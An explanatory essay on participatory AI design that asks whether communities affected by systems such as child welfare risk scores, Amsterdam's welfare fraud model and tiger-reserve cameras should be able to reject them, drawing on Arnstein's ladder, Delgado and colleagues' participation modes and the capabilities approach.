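# Participation as an end in itself: should affected people be able to reject an AI system?

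## Participation, consultation and control

A child welfare agency plans to score families on the risk that a child will be harmed, and it invites parents, caseworkers and lawyers to comment on the design. It asks them which records the score should use and how it should appear on a caseworker's screen. Some participants think there should be no score at all. In participatory AI projects like this one, people outside the development team, usually those the system will affect, help shape it. How much influence they have varies widely, and the agency now has to decide whether "don't build it" counts as an answer to its questions.

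Child welfare agencies already use such scores. In the systems described in *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (Stapleton, Lee and colleagues, 2022), a model learns from government records of past cases, such as earlier reports about a family and sometimes criminal or benefits data. For each new case, it estimates the likelihood of a recorded event that stands in for abuse or neglect, and workers see the estimate when they decide which families to investigate. In 2022, agencies in at least seven US states were using or deploying these models. New York City's agency has scored families since 2018 and now runs six algorithms with very little public oversight, according to Defector's *New York's Use Of AI For Family Policing* (2026). The agency says the algorithms don't need public oversight because they only rank cases for staff to review.

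In autumn 2021, Amsterdam was developing Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation. The city presented the plan to its Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body of benefit recipients, advocates and others. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that after hearing the council, the city cut the number of variables in the score and dropped some that could introduce bias, including age. The members still objected, and in March 2022 they wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop, and that it was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead with a live pilot in 2023 but ended it that November, because the model was wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often than others and was no better than a caseworker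 at finding applications that needed a closer look. The council's comments affected the design, but its objection to the project apparently had no effect. The pilot's manager doubted that the council would ever have agreed, because he thought there was too much emotion in the group about the benefits system.

The same disagreement can arise over different kinds of systems. Police face recognition scans people who are only walking down a street. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) responds to the British government's public consultation on the legal framework for this technology. A companion announcement, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), promises safeguards and an independent watchdog, on the assumption that police will keep using it. Allocation algorithms help to decide who gets scarce goods such as public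 housing. Employers install software that tracks productivity. General-purpose models such as ChatGPT reach even further. Data & Society's *Shaping AI Systems By Shifting Power* (2023) points out that ChatGPT's launch upended homework overnight, and that the large technology companies had not invited teachers', artists' or writers' unions to shape such systems. *The Right to AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) argues that models that influence hiring, credit and public debate are now a kind of infrastructure, which the public should help to govern. Deciding whom to invite to a meeting about such a model is much harder than deciding whom to invite to the child welfare agency's.

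### Stakeholders, affected communities and consultation

A *stakeholder* is anyone who builds, buys or uses a system or whose life it affects, including people who never chose to deal with it. The stakeholders in a family risk score include the county officials who pay for it, the vendor, the staff who read it, and the parents and children it describes. An *affected community* is the stakeholders whose lives a system changes but who do not control it, in this case mainly the parents and children. As Data & Society notes, the people an algorithm affects most are often not its users, so a developer can test a product thoroughly with users and never meet those people.

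Caseworkers are a less clear case. They have power over families, but Stapleton and colleagues observe that they have little say over the tools their managers give them. Some of the caseworkers interviewed feared being blamed if they overruled a score and a child then died.

*Consultation* means asking stakeholders for their views while keeping full control of the decision. It can still be sincere and lead to changes. Amsterdam, for example, consulted its council in this sense and altered the model as a result.

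### Arnstein's ladder

The usual way of telling consultation from control comes from American city planning in the 1960s. Sherry Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation for Model Cities, a federal programme for run-down neighbourhoods whose rules called for residents to have access to decisions. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein (1969) defined citizen participation as "citizen power", meaning a redistribution of power that lets people shut out of politics and the economy help set goals, allocate money and run programmes. She then ranked eight practices that officials called participation by how much power citizens had over the result, and divided them into three groups.

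| Rung | Group | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Citizen power | Residents run a programme and negotiate the terms on which outsiders may change it |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizen power | Residents hold most of the seats, or a veto, over a particular plan |
| 6. Partnership | Citizen power | Residents and officials share decisions under rules that neither side can change alone |
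| 5. Placation | Tokenism | Residents advise, perhaps from a few seats on a board, and officials keep the right to decide |
| 4. Consultation | Tokenism | Officials gather opinions through surveys, meetings and hearings |
| 3. Informing | Tokenism | Officials tell residents about a plan, often too late for them to influence it |
| 2. Therapy | Non-participation | Experts try to cure residents of their supposed failings |
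| 1. Manipulation | Non-participation | Officials seat residents on committees in order to engineer their support |

Her main claim is that participation without redistributed power "maintains the status quo". Officials can show that they considered all sides, while only some of those sides benefit. In one of her examples, which resembles the family score case, officials ask a neighbourhood group to sign a proposal for a service centre costing $2 million a year. Nobody tells the signers that the centre will only refer people to the same old agencies across town, or asks whether the neighbourhood needs such a centre. Once it opens, the agencies refuse to see anyone without a referral slip, so the proposal the residents signed has made it slightly harder for them to get help.

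In another example, surveys repeatedly found that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds. Arnstein thought that most of the women had answered without knowing their options, and had asked for something small in the hope of getting it. If they had known that free health insurance was possible, they might have ranked playgrounds lower. A questionnaire about the design of a risk score has the same weakness if respondents do not know that they can answer "no score", or what else the agency could do with the money.

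Arnstein's evidence is a set of cases from programmes she knew from the inside, chosen to illustrate a typology she called provocative, and one of them counts against her claim. Planners in Denver assumed that residents whom local shopkeepers overcharged needed consumer education. The residents explained that the same shopkeepers gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, which often nobody else nearby would do, and the two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead. This consultation replaced one project with another. Her claim is therefore easier to defend if it is about guarantees. People who are only consulted may get what they want, but they have no means of insisting on it. Arnstein comes close to saying this herself when she complains that consultation offers "no assurance" that officials will take citizens' concerns into account.

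About fifteen of the first seventy-five Model Cities reached some significant degree of power-sharing, in all but one of them because citizens angrily demanded it. In Philadelphia, community leaders protested when the city asked them to endorse a finished application of more than 400 pages. They gained five of the eleven seats on the policy committee and a rule that no plan could go to the city council until they had reviewed it and settled any differences. Arnstein calls this a veto, and it belongs to partnership, two rungs below the top of her ladder. Residents could delay a plan, but they did not run the programme, and federal law left the final decision to the city council.

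Arnstein listed the ladder's faults herself. It treats the powerless and the powerful as two blocs, though each contains rival groups and interests, and real programmes might need 150 rungs. She also set out the arguments against community control, including that it costs more, fragments public services and can hand power to opportunists from within the community. She wrote that these arguments were "not to be taken lightly", but replied with the view of community control's advocates that every other way of ending their victimisation had failed.

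Writers on AI have adopted the ladder with few changes. *The urban right to AI* (2026) places many participatory AI initiatives in its tokenistic middle, because they run surveys and one-off consultations without giving anyone an enforceable right of influence. Mushkani and colleagues likewise rate ordinary practice as informing or consultation at best. But the ladder measures only how much power people have, and an AI project involves many decisions. Parents could share power equally with an agency over which variables a model uses but have none over whether to build it.

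### Four questions and four modes

*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) separates these matters. It reviews nine traditions of participation, from workplace design to deliberative democracy, and draws from them four questions to ask about any project.

- *Why is participation needed?* The motive may be instrumental, such as a better product or more profit, or normative, meaning that including the people affected is simply right. A project can have both.
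- *What is on the table?* Participants may rank options that experts have drawn up, or they may help to define the problem.
- *Who is involved?* Organisers may pick people whom they know, draw a random sample, or seek out marginalised groups.
- *What form does participation take?* It may be a poll, a discussion with experts or a workshop. In some projects participants train a model of their own preferences, which then votes in their place.

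An earlier version, *Stakeholder Participation in AI* (Delgado, Yang and colleagues, 2021), had a fifth question, about how power is distributed, which cut across the other four. The 2023 version replaces that question with a scale of four modes. Project leaders *consult* stakeholders when they collect their preferences, and *include* them when stakeholders can deliberate about options fixed in advance. They *collaborate* with stakeholders who help create the candidate designs. Stakeholders *own* a project when they both shape the procedure and decide the outcome. Each of the four questions can be answered with any of the four modes.

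The family score can serve as an example. Here are two invented versions of the project, one at each end of the scale.

| Question | The agency consults | Families own the process |
|---|---|---|
| Why? | To reduce wrong flags and complaints | Because families are entitled to a say in how the agency watches them |
| What is on the table? | Which records to use and how to display the number | Whether to have a score, and what else the money could pay for |
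| Who? | A dozen parents whom the agency selects | Delegates whom a parents' organisation elects |
| What form? | One survey | Meetings for which the delegates set the agenda and the voting rule |

A real project may not fit a single column of the table. Stapleton and colleagues contrast their study with earlier workshops by Brown and co-authors, who worked with a child welfare agency and asked staff and community members about particular design choices. Stapleton's team worked independently of any agency and asked whether agencies should use predictive models at all. They held seven workshops with 35 people, mostly caseworkers and parents with experience of the child welfare system. Of the 32 who answered a survey, 19 disagreed that current models would lead to better outcomes, 5 agreed and 8 were neutral. Participants proposed giving money directly to families instead, and some wanted to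 abolish the system. The team recruited through its own contacts and a parents' organisation, so these numbers don't measure opinion among families in general.

These workshops opened about as much to discussion as a project can, but they gave participants very little power, since the researchers chose the questions and no agency had committed to acting on the answers. Many participants also suggested design changes, such as leaving out postcodes, in case agencies kept the models anyway. An agency that had asked only about design could have collected the same suggestions and mistaken them for consent.

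Agencies and companies seldom put the whole project up for discussion. Most of the AI projects that Delgado and colleagues surveyed were consultative, and people who had run such projects told them that often only the manner of deployment was open to debate. Delgado and colleagues had found in 2021 that legislation required the risk tools in parts of the public sector, so the project team had no decision-making power to give participants. The framework has also had some use outside AI design. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025), a review of studies that use imagined futures to explore the effects of technology, sorted 59 works by the same modes and found that consultation was the most common, with 21, followed by collaboration, with 17.

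Delgado and colleagues write that the 2023 framework is descriptive and does not imply that every participatory project should aim for ownership. Participation takes time that people may not have. One practitioner objected that full participation would bring participants into the office to make every decision, so that "they don't have a life to live". Delgado and colleagues rightly call this a straw man. People can have a say in the few decisions that matter most without attending every meeting. Delgado and colleagues also reject the claim that any participation is better than none, since a token exercise can use up people's labour and crowd out a more serious one.

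People who want the child welfare agency to use no score at all rely on two claims. They say that participation matters for its own sake, apart from any improvement in the system that results, and that the people taking part should be able to reject the system. Someone can hold either claim without the other. One person may think that families deserve a hearing as a matter of respect but that elected officials should make the decision. Another may care only about results and still want families to be able to stop a score, because they would be the first to recognise a bad one.

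## Valuing participation as a means and as an end

Participation has *instrumental value* when it helps achieve something else. Parents on a design panel may help a child welfare agency build a more accurate score, or their presence may lead other families to trust it. The *intrinsic value* of participation is the value it has even if it doesn't improve the system. An agency that cared only about instrumental value would have no reason to invite parents once it found a cheaper way to get the same accuracy and trust.

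### Means and ends in development projects

People who ran aid projects argued over this distinction long before AI designers did. In the community development programmes of the 1950s and 1960s, governments usually drew up the plans and then asked villagers to help carry them out, so participation was a means to a well or a clinic. By the early 1980s critics wanted participation as an end, meaning that poor people should gain the power to make and act on their own decisions. *Paradoxes of Participation* (Cleaver, 1999) describes one camp as arguing from efficiency, meaning better project results, and the other from empowerment.

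White (1996), in *Depoliticising development*, sorted participation in projects into four types by what organisers and participants each wanted from it. In Zambia, government departments set up women's groups partly to show that they had popular support, and many members stayed on the membership lists only in case a loan became available. White calls this nominal participation. Participation is instrumental when villagers supply the labour for a school because the funders will pay only for materials. It is representative when people use it to influence a project, as some Bangladeshi fishing families did when they planned a cooperative with a local NGO. It is transformative when deciding and acting together changes what people understand and feel able to do.

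White's example of this kind of participation comes from a hillside in the Philippines. The local shop charged 50% more than shops in the town, which was four hours' walk away, so 25 families set up a consumers' cooperative and gradually worked out its constitution and by-laws. Later, during a presidential election, the mayor told the villagers to vote for Marcos and would not answer their questions. All 398 of them spoiled their ballot papers. The NGO's organiser, who had never discussed a boycott with them, asked why. A farmer replied that they wanted the government run the way they managed their store. White describes such participation as both a means to empowerment and an end in itself. She adds that refusing to take part may sometimes empower people most.

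Cleaver was more critical of how agencies had used the idea of empowerment. In water projects they counted women's labour as both cheap and empowering, and they described poor women who paid for water as "empowered" consumers. There was some small-scale evidence that participation made projects more efficient, but little that it improved the lives of the most vulnerable people in the long run, and the case for empowerment relied heavily on assertions that the approach was right. This criticism matters for AI too, because an agency may claim either that taking part makes parents more powerful or that parents are entitled to take part. Evidence can test the first claim, but a disappointing evaluation doesn't refute the second. An agency that calls participation "an end" without saying which it means protects the first claim from evidence.

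### Fiorino's three reasons

Environmental officials had a similar argument about nuclear plants, toxic chemicals and waste dumps. Fiorino, then a policy adviser at the US Environmental Protection Agency, complained in *Environmental Risk and Democratic Process* (1989) that researchers tested ways of informing the public about risk but hardly studied how the public could inform officials and experts. In 1990 he set out three reasons for involving lay people in decisions about risk. *Rationales for public participation in environmental policy and governance*, by Wesselink, Paavola and colleagues, combines these reasons with later work by Andy Stirling and defines them as follows.

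- The *instrumental* reason is that participation makes a decision easier to carry out. It restores credibility, calms conflict and heads off later challenges. Participants can discuss the details of a policy but not its goals.
- The *substantive* reason is that non-experts see problems and solutions that experts miss, so participation improves the decision. What they say can change the goals.
- The *normative* reason is that democratic ideals require it. Everyone whom a decision affects should have influence over it, which also counters the power of established interests.

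Advocates often present all three reasons together, as if one process could serve them all. Wesselink and colleagues doubt this, because organisers would invite different people for each reason. An agency with an instrumental reason invites people who could block the risk score or whose cooperation it needs, such as the caseworkers' union. An agency with a substantive reason would look for people who know something it doesn't, perhaps parents who have been through an investigation and found mistakes in their records. An agency with a normative reason would invite every family that the score might describe, even those with nothing new to tell it.

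The instrumental and substantive reasons both treat participation as a means, and the instrumental one seems to be the most common among officials. Wesselink and colleagues cite a survey of England's 150 highway authorities, 71% of which replied, that found mainly instrumental motives and few normative ones. Instrumental reasons also dominated their interviews with 43 environmental professionals in eleven European countries, where some gave a fourth, "legalistic" reason, that the law required the exercise. AI researchers give similar reasons. All 80 papers that Delgado and colleagues reviewed gave a better user experience as a goal, and 52 aimed to fit a system more closely to people's preferences and values. These are the reasons people give to interviewers and in journals, and they may hold others too. An official who says that consultation speeds up a road scheme may also think that residents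 are owed it.

### What "an end in itself" can mean

*Beyond Participatory AI* (Maas and Moreno Inglés, 2024) describes as the intrinsic goal of participation what Delgado and colleagues call the normative motive. In this account, taking part realises political values such as freedom and equality, supports people's self-determination, and can reduce the gap in power between those who develop AI and those who live with it.

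One reason to value participation as an end is that taking part is good for the person who does it. People can enjoy working out a decision with their neighbours as they enjoy playing in a band, whether or not it changes anything. This end is real but modest. White points out that people also want leisure, and that they often turn up only because they don't trust anyone else to look after their interests. The benefit to the participant also doesn't explain why parents should take part in decisions about a risk score in particular, if they would get as much from running a football club.

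Another idea is that a decision is legitimate only if the people it affects helped to make it. "Legitimate" can mean either that people accept a decision or that whoever made it had the right to make it. A good publicity campaign might win acceptance without participation, and Delgado and colleagues accordingly list legitimacy for the designers among the instrumental motives. In the second sense, participation is part of what makes a decision legitimate, as winning a vote is part of what makes someone an elected mayor. People need not all speak for themselves. In Tanzanian village meetings that Cleaver studied, fewer women than men spoke, but the other women had chosen and briefed those who did for that meeting.

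The remaining idea is that participation builds lasting power or skill. Carole Pateman's *Participation and Democratic Theory* (1970) argued that people acquire the abilities and confidence that democracy needs by taking part, especially at work. The Philippine cooperative illustrates this, but participation is still a means here. If the families could have gained the same confidence and organisation from a training course, this reason for letting them run the shop would have disappeared. This is easy to mistake for valuing participation as an end, because the benefit is not an improvement in the project itself and so meets the usual definition of intrinsic value. Maas and Moreno Inglés's hope of narrowing the gap in power is also a hope about results.

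This differs from ordinary instrumental value because the participants themselves benefit. A vendor wants fewer complaints about its software, while parents may want an organisation that outlasts the project. But White observes that poor people rarely name empowerment as their main concern. On the hillside, empowerment was the NGO's aim first, and the families came to share it through running the cooperative.

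### If a model could predict the answer

To separate these ideas, suppose the child welfare agency has a model that predicts what local families would decide about a risk score if they met, heard the evidence and voted. Everyone knows that the model is never wrong. It predicts that the families would vote to build the score but leave out benefit records. The agency does this without asking anybody, and the families get the system they would have chosen.

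Nothing is missing under the substantive reason for participation, since the agency has everything the families' knowledge would have contributed. Their absence might still matter for the instrumental reason, because people can resent a decision they had no part in, even one they would have made themselves. But that depends on how they feel, and a well-written leaflet might be enough to reassure them.

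Such a model leaves out the activity of deciding together, which some people value in itself, and the skills people gain from it. If the NGO had used one in the Philippines, the 25 families would have got the same shop with the same by-laws but no practice in arguing about how to run it, and they might well have voted as the mayor told them. The NGO could perhaps have taught them these skills in some other way.

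The loss of legitimacy is harder to make up. If a decision is legitimate only when the people it affects helped to make it, then the agency's decision isn't legitimate, however accurate its model is. Similarly, a doctor who is sure that a patient would agree to an operation still has to ask, and may act on a guess about the patient's wishes only when the patient can't answer. The comparison is imperfect, since an operation concerns one person's body and a score covers thousands of families who disagree with each other. A sceptic could also say that the unease comes from distrust, because real predictions go wrong, real agencies have their own interests, and people find it hard to ignore this even when told to. Distrust probably explains part of the unease, but few people would let surgeons stop asking patients even if a model could predict the patients' answers perfectly.

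If the families themselves voted to use the model and could vote to stop, most of the objection seems to go away, because the agency would be acting on their authority. This is so even though they would still spend no evenings discussing benefit records. In the original version, the agency chose to consult the model and could have ignored its answer. So the legitimacy argument leaves out the families' control over that decision, more than the work of making it.

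There may also be no fixed answer to what a community "would decide". Fiorino discusses an essay by Robert Reich, who criticised officials for treating public preferences as already formed, so that lobbying or analysis need only reveal them. Reich thought that people work out shared values partly by deliberating. If he is right, the answer depends on how the meeting goes. "No score" might win if the meeting began with other ways to spend the money, and lose if it began with a demonstration of the software. The agency would have to choose which imaginary meeting the model should predict, so it would be making part of the families' decision for them.

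### Models that stand in for participants

The voting models that participants in some AI projects train on their own preferences are rough versions of such a model. A practitioner told Delgado and colleagues that a system for allocating resources had to make each allocation within about a minute and a half, and that nobody could vote a hundred times a day.

In that project, participants expressed their preferences by choosing between pairs of cases, and their priorities changed as they chose. Someone might start by favouring resources close to home and then begin to wonder about poverty and income elsewhere. The practitioner compared modelling such people to trying to hit a moving target. A voting model therefore records what a person valued at one time, and Delgado and colleagues warn that it can become outdated. The training gave people some of what others hope to get from participation,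 since they considered other people's claims and revised their own, but all of this happened before the model cast any votes.

The model's votes can still have some authority if the person trained it knowing what it was for, as a shareholder can appoint a proxy for a meeting. That authority depends on the person being able to correct the model or withdraw it. A language model that plays the part of a parent has no such authority, because no parent appointed it or can dismiss it. Delgado and colleagues note that some researchers have used language models to generate synthetic user research, believing that the output can stand in for human experience. Human stand-ins can have the same defect. In one education project, educators played the part of children, who had not chosen them.

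Corsi, Melis and colleagues (2025), in *From inclusion to illusion*, argue that proxies and simulations can misrepresent marginalised people and leave communities with less control. They draw on earlier papers, including Delgado and colleagues', and offer no new data. Better models may well fix the misrepresentation, but they would not fix the loss of control, which remained in the thought experiment even though the predictions were perfect.

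The voting models can also express less than the people who train them. They choose between outcomes within a system, such as which of two areas should receive a resource, but their training gives them no way to vote against having the system. A team could ask a language model whether parents would want a risk score at all, but the team could still go ahead if the answer was no.

### From having a say to being able to refuse

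Harvey Brooks, whose work Fiorino reviews, valued participation for its own sake but did not go as far as a veto, a binding power to stop a system. Brooks called lay participation "an intrinsic political value", yet favoured citizens' juries or commissions on selected issues, and thought that officials should turn to the public only when "appeal from the experts becomes necessary". These positions are compatible, just as a court can owe both parties a hearing without letting either decide the case. Stirling (2008), in *"Opening up" and "closing down"*, distinguishes appraising a technology from committing to it. In these terms, Brooks gave the public a role in appraisal but left commitment to others. Stirling also warns that organisers can frame participation, like expert analysis, to justify a choice.

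The purely practical case for a veto is that families can spot a bad score, and that an agency has a strong motive to listen to them early if it knows they can stop the project. The second point follows from Wesselink and colleagues' account, in which organisers with instrumental motives invite precisely those who have the power to block. But this case depends on the veto's results. If families turned down too many useful systems, or if an independent inspector caught harmful ones more reliably, the same argument would support giving the power to the inspector.

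Maas and Moreno Inglés connect the two claims. They hold that participation's intrinsic value is realised only on the highest rungs of Arnstein's ladder, where citizens have power over the outcome. Real control, they add, would require, among other things, that citizens be able to refuse to have a system developed at all. The argument needs three premises.

1. Participation matters for its own sake because people are entitled to govern the things that shape their lives.
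2. People govern something only if their decision about it takes effect, so giving advice is not enough.
3. Whether a system should exist at all is one of the things they are entitled to govern.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which follows only if the value of participation lies in self-determination. For Brooks, or anyone who thinks a hearing is a form of respect, consultation already has some intrinsic value, so Maas and Moreno Inglés overstate their case when they confine that value to the top of the ladder. Without the third premise, the argument might justify only control over a system's details.

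Even with all three premises, the argument supports a share in the decision but not yet a veto. Taxpayers, and children whom a score might protect, can also say that the decision shapes their lives, and an equal vote would give everyone some control. Defenders of a veto for the affected community must add either that the community is the best judge of what is good for its members or that, without a veto, it remains subject to power it cannot check.

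## The argument that communities should judge what is good for them

*Envisioning Communities* (Bondi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) defends in detail the claim that a community is the best judge of its own good. The paper comes from "AI for social good", a field that applies AI to problems such as disease and poaching. Bondi and colleagues complain that the field has never agreed on what "good" means, and they cite a critic who pointed out that the label is vague enough to cover both police reform and predictive policing. Instead of offering a stricter definition, they argue that whether a project does good depends on its setting, so the people who live there have to decide. To help them, Bondi and colleagues propose a way of describing benefits and harms, taken from the capabilities approach in philosophy and economics, and a procedure called PACT (Participatory Approach to enable Capabilities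 in communiTies).

### Functionings and capabilities

The economist Amartya Sen began to develop the capabilities approach in the 1970s because he thought neither resources nor happiness was a good measure of how well a person's life goes. He looked instead at what people can do and be. Being well nourished, travelling and taking part in village life are *functionings*. A *capability* is a real opportunity to achieve a functioning, whether or not the person takes it. In *Human Rights and Capabilities* (2005), Sen gives the example of Gandhi's fasts against British rule. Gandhi was as hungry as a famine victim, but he could have eaten, so he had a capability the famine victim lacked.

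Bondi and colleagues often call capabilities *substantive liberties*, to distinguish them from freedoms that exist only on paper. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011), a woman has the right to vote but can't use it, because she lives 200 kilometres from the nearest polling station and has no transport. Owning something may not be enough either. A bicycle makes someone more mobile only if they can ride it, the roads are good enough and, for women in some places, custom allows them to cycle.

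An AI system can expand one person's capabilities while reducing another's. Bondi and colleagues discuss predictive policing, which may send more officers into an area. Some residents may be safer from robbery and go out more, while others, from groups that the police already treat harshly, may have less freedom.

### The case against adding up benefits

The classical utilitarian alternative is to add up everyone's benefits, subtract the harms and choose the project with the highest total. Bondi and colleagues suspect that this appeals to scientists because it turns a moral decision into maximising a function. They compare it to training a model on unbalanced data. The model can score well overall by getting the largest class right, even if it does badly on a small one. Similarly, a project can have the highest total even if it harms a minority.

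Bondi and colleagues give the example of the contact-tracing apps of the Covid-19 pandemic, which promised a large benefit to public health but threatened people's privacy. To combine the benefit and the harm into one total, somebody must decide how much privacy to give up for a lower risk of infection. People disagree about that, and some, such as a journalist who meets confidential sources, have much more to lose than others. Bondi and colleagues conclude that the answer depends on which liberties people value most and which they would give up.

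A looser test is whether a project leaves society better off. Bondi and colleagues reject this too, because it still measures total benefit and so ignores who receives it. They add that it gives no special weight to basic rights, and that it takes people's preferences as they stand, even though they might want something else in better circumstances. A project can also pass this test when the same money would have done far more good elsewhere.

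Nussbaum, a philosopher who developed the capabilities approach alongside Sen, gives an example in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements* (2003) of how preferences can be a poor measure of importance. Motorcyclists might pay quite a lot for the right to ride without a helmet, while many citizens would pay little for the right to vote. Nussbaum still holds that voting is a basic entitlement and that riding without a helmet is not.

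These objections are stronger against crude utilitarian calculations than against utilitarianism in general. A careful utilitarian would count everything the minority stands to lose and compare the project with every alternative. But the total can still be positive when a few people lose something basic. Utilitarians would accept that loss, whereas Bondi and colleagues say that one person's capabilities should never be treated as a means to someone else's welfare.

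### PACT and its guiding questions

Under PACT, researchers involve the affected groups from the start. These groups choose which capabilities the project should expand, take part throughout the design and judge the results. Bondi and colleagues offer twelve guiding questions covering three kinds of task.

- *Running the partnership.* Who are the affected communities, and who represents the marginalised people within them? How will the partners sustain the work, and how would they end it? What do participants receive for their time? How can the partners take account of conflicting viewpoints, and how do they respond to people's concerns?
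- *Choosing capabilities.* What do the different groups want to be able to do or be? What matters most to the most vulnerable? Would any of these gains lead to others, as learning to read helps people find work? How closely do the project's values match the community's?
- *Judging the results.* How does the system affect everyone's capabilities? Does it damage any that people value, and do they accept the trade? What should the AI researcher's own role be?

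None of the twelve questions asks whether the community needs AI at all. One asks what people wish to achieve "through the implementation of the project", which assumes there will be one. Bondi and colleagues avoided yes-or-no questions because they feared that researchers would treat a checklist as an easy seal of approval. The precaution was sensible, but it rules out asking whether to build a system, since that is a yes-or-no question.

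Ismail and Kumar (2021) did three years of fieldwork with women health workers and women from marginalised communities. Bondi and colleagues credit their paper, *AI in Global Health*, with the view that communities should decide "whether and how" to use AI. Design work should start only once the community has agreed that AI may be useful. Bondi and colleagues also want the partners to agree at the outset that community representatives, like the designers, have the power to end the project. In one of their scenarios, a community finds it acceptable to hunt elephants while the designers want to stop poaching. Researchers should raise such a conflict early, and they may have to give up the project if discussion fails. The community may also have no interest in the system.

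This is a power to reject, but it covers only what the researchers control. They can promise to stop their own work, but a forest department could still buy a similar system from somebody else.

In PACT, Bondi and colleagues prefer deliberation to majority votes, aiming for decisions everyone can reasonably accept. They point out that most of a community might favour a polluting factory by a river, while the people living next to the factory would suffer. Deliberation still leaves open who belongs to the community.

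### Cameras in a tiger reserve

The paper briefly mentions anti-poaching cameras, which are a good case for comparing total utility with residents' own assessment. Similipal, a tiger reserve in eastern India, has 100 to 150 cameras connected to TrailGuard AI, a system that looks for poachers among the people and animals in the pictures. WebJosh's *AI-fit cameras in Similipal Tiger Reserve send poaching plummeting* reports that the system helped officials arrest 96 poachers and seize more than 86 guns in ten months. The OECD's *AI Surveillance Prevents Major Poaching Attempt in Odisha's Similipal Sanctuary* (2026) describes a later case in which the cameras detected 39 armed poachers, whom the authorities then arrested. The system evidently finds poachers, though arrests don't show how many animals survived.

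The best evidence of harm comes from another reserve, Corbett in northern India, where the authorities used camera traps and drones to monitor wildlife. Trishant Simlai, a researcher at Cambridge, spent 14 months interviewing 270 people who lived nearby. According to the University of Cambridge, women went into the forest to collect firewood and herbs, and many spent long hours there to escape difficult homes. They sang as they worked, which kept elephants and tigers at a distance. Near the cameras they sang more quietly because they didn't know who was watching or listening, which made them more likely to surprise an animal. A tiger has since killed one of the women Simlai interviewed, though nobody has shown that the cameras contributed to her death.

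Simlai also found that rangers flew drones over women to scare them away from resources they had a legal right to collect. In 2017 a camera trap photographed an autistic woman relieving herself, and local men working as temporary forest staff circulated the picture. Down To Earth reports that people from her village set the cameras on fire. The Independent's *Wildlife camera traps used to spy on and harass women* reports that reserve officials called the allegation that forest officers misused the cameras "absurd".

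Suppose that a reserve like Corbett plans to install cameras like Similipal's. In this made-up example, 10,000 people elsewhere each gain one unit of utility from knowing that the tigers are safer, and 300 women who use the forest each lose 20. The net gain is 10,000 minus 6,000, or 4,000, so by this measure the cameras are worth having. If the women have long since given up expecting privacy, they may report a loss of only 5 each. Their resignation then raises the net gain to 8,500 and makes the project look better.

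Residents making a capabilities assessment would start with what the women can do in the forest now and ask whether they could still do it with the cameras there. The women can gather fuel, move about in reasonable safety, relieve themselves in private and spend time with friends away from home. Some of these activities support others, and some require a group. Singing together, for example, gives the women company and protects them with its noise, which one woman singing alone couldn't do. If the new cameras had the effects that Simlai describes, the plan would fail this assessment, even if people elsewhere were pleased with the results for tigers.

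The residents might well accept a different plan. Rajasthan's forest department is installing AI cameras in several reserves that alert forest officers and field staff when a tiger approaches a settlement, according to The Pioneer's *Rajasthan to use AI surveillance system in wildlife sanctuaries* (2026). Villagers could ask to receive those alerts too. Mongabay's *AI tiger-warning system rooted in local knowledge stalls for lack of support* (2026) describes a project in Nepal that draws on forest communities' knowledge of deer and monkey alarm calls. Shatsang's *From hunters to conservationists* reports that camera traps support the residents' own tradition of forest protection in Shirui, a village in north-eastern India. Similar equipment can be welcome in one village and hated in another, which supports Bondi and colleagues' view that no general rule can settle whether a project does good.

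### The argument in steps

The argument for letting residents make this assessment, and for letting them turn the cameras down, goes as follows.

1. Whether a project does good depends on whether it helps people to lead lives that they have reason to value.
2. The people it affects are best placed to say which lives those are.
3. Someone who cannot return a negative verdict is not really judging.
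4. So the people affected must be able to find the system unnecessary.

A utilitarian would dispute the opening step, and so would anyone who cares about tigers for their own sake. For those who accept it, much depends on what Sen's phrase "have reason to value" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out three interpretations. If people have reason to value whatever they have concluded is valuable, residents can hardly be wrong about their own good. If some things are valuable whatever anyone thinks, a wise outsider might know better than the residents do. On the third interpretation, people have reason to value what they would value after proper reflection or public discussion, so residents are good judges only if they have reflected or discussed the matter properly. Bondi and colleagues seem closest to this interpretation, since they want communities to reach a consensus by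 deliberating.

### Preferences shaped by deprivation

People who have had little for a long time often stop hoping for more. Nussbaum, following Sen, uses these *adaptive preferences* to argue against measuring utility, because women who have adjusted to second-class status may say they are satisfied. Bondi and colleagues make a similar point against the "better than before" test, but it also counts against their own proposal. If deprivation distorts people's survey answers, it may also distort their verdict on an AI system.

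Part of the reply is that discussion can raise people's expectations. Bondi and colleagues suggest, among other methods, asking a group to imagine a perfect solution, which might have helped the mothers in Arnstein's example who asked only for playgrounds. Bondi and colleagues would also give particular weight to the priorities of the most vulnerable.

Adaptation also affects acceptance more than refusal, because it mostly leads people to put up with things. Women who expect men to watch them everywhere may say that the cameras don't bother them. If even these women object, there is more reason to believe them. Adaptation can sometimes lead to refusal too, as when a woman who grew up believing that reading was not for her might turn down a useful literacy app. Still, anyone who worries about adaptive preferences should be more suspicious when a community accepts a system than when it rejects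 one.

### A fixed list or public reasoning

Nussbaum's answer to adaptive preferences is a list of ten central capabilities. They include life, bodily health, bodily integrity, affiliation with other people, play, and control over one's political and material environment. A just society guarantees every citizen at least a minimum of each, and more of one doesn't make up for the lack of another. She thinks it is dangerous to let each society decide what people are entitled to, because many traditions have treated women as second-class citizens.

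The events at Corbett lend this worry some support. Simlai found that male villagers, as well as local officials, used the technology to monitor women. A village meeting dominated by men might have approved the cameras for that reason.

Sen accepts lists made for a particular purpose but opposes a single, final one "chosen by theorists without any general social discussion or public reasoning". He argues that discussion changes what people recognise as important. In 1947 it was reasonable for India to concentrate on basic health and elementary education, but internet access has since become important too. Feminist economists drew attention to freedoms, such as freedom from fixed family roles, that earlier thinkers had barely noticed. A list fixed too early would have left these out.

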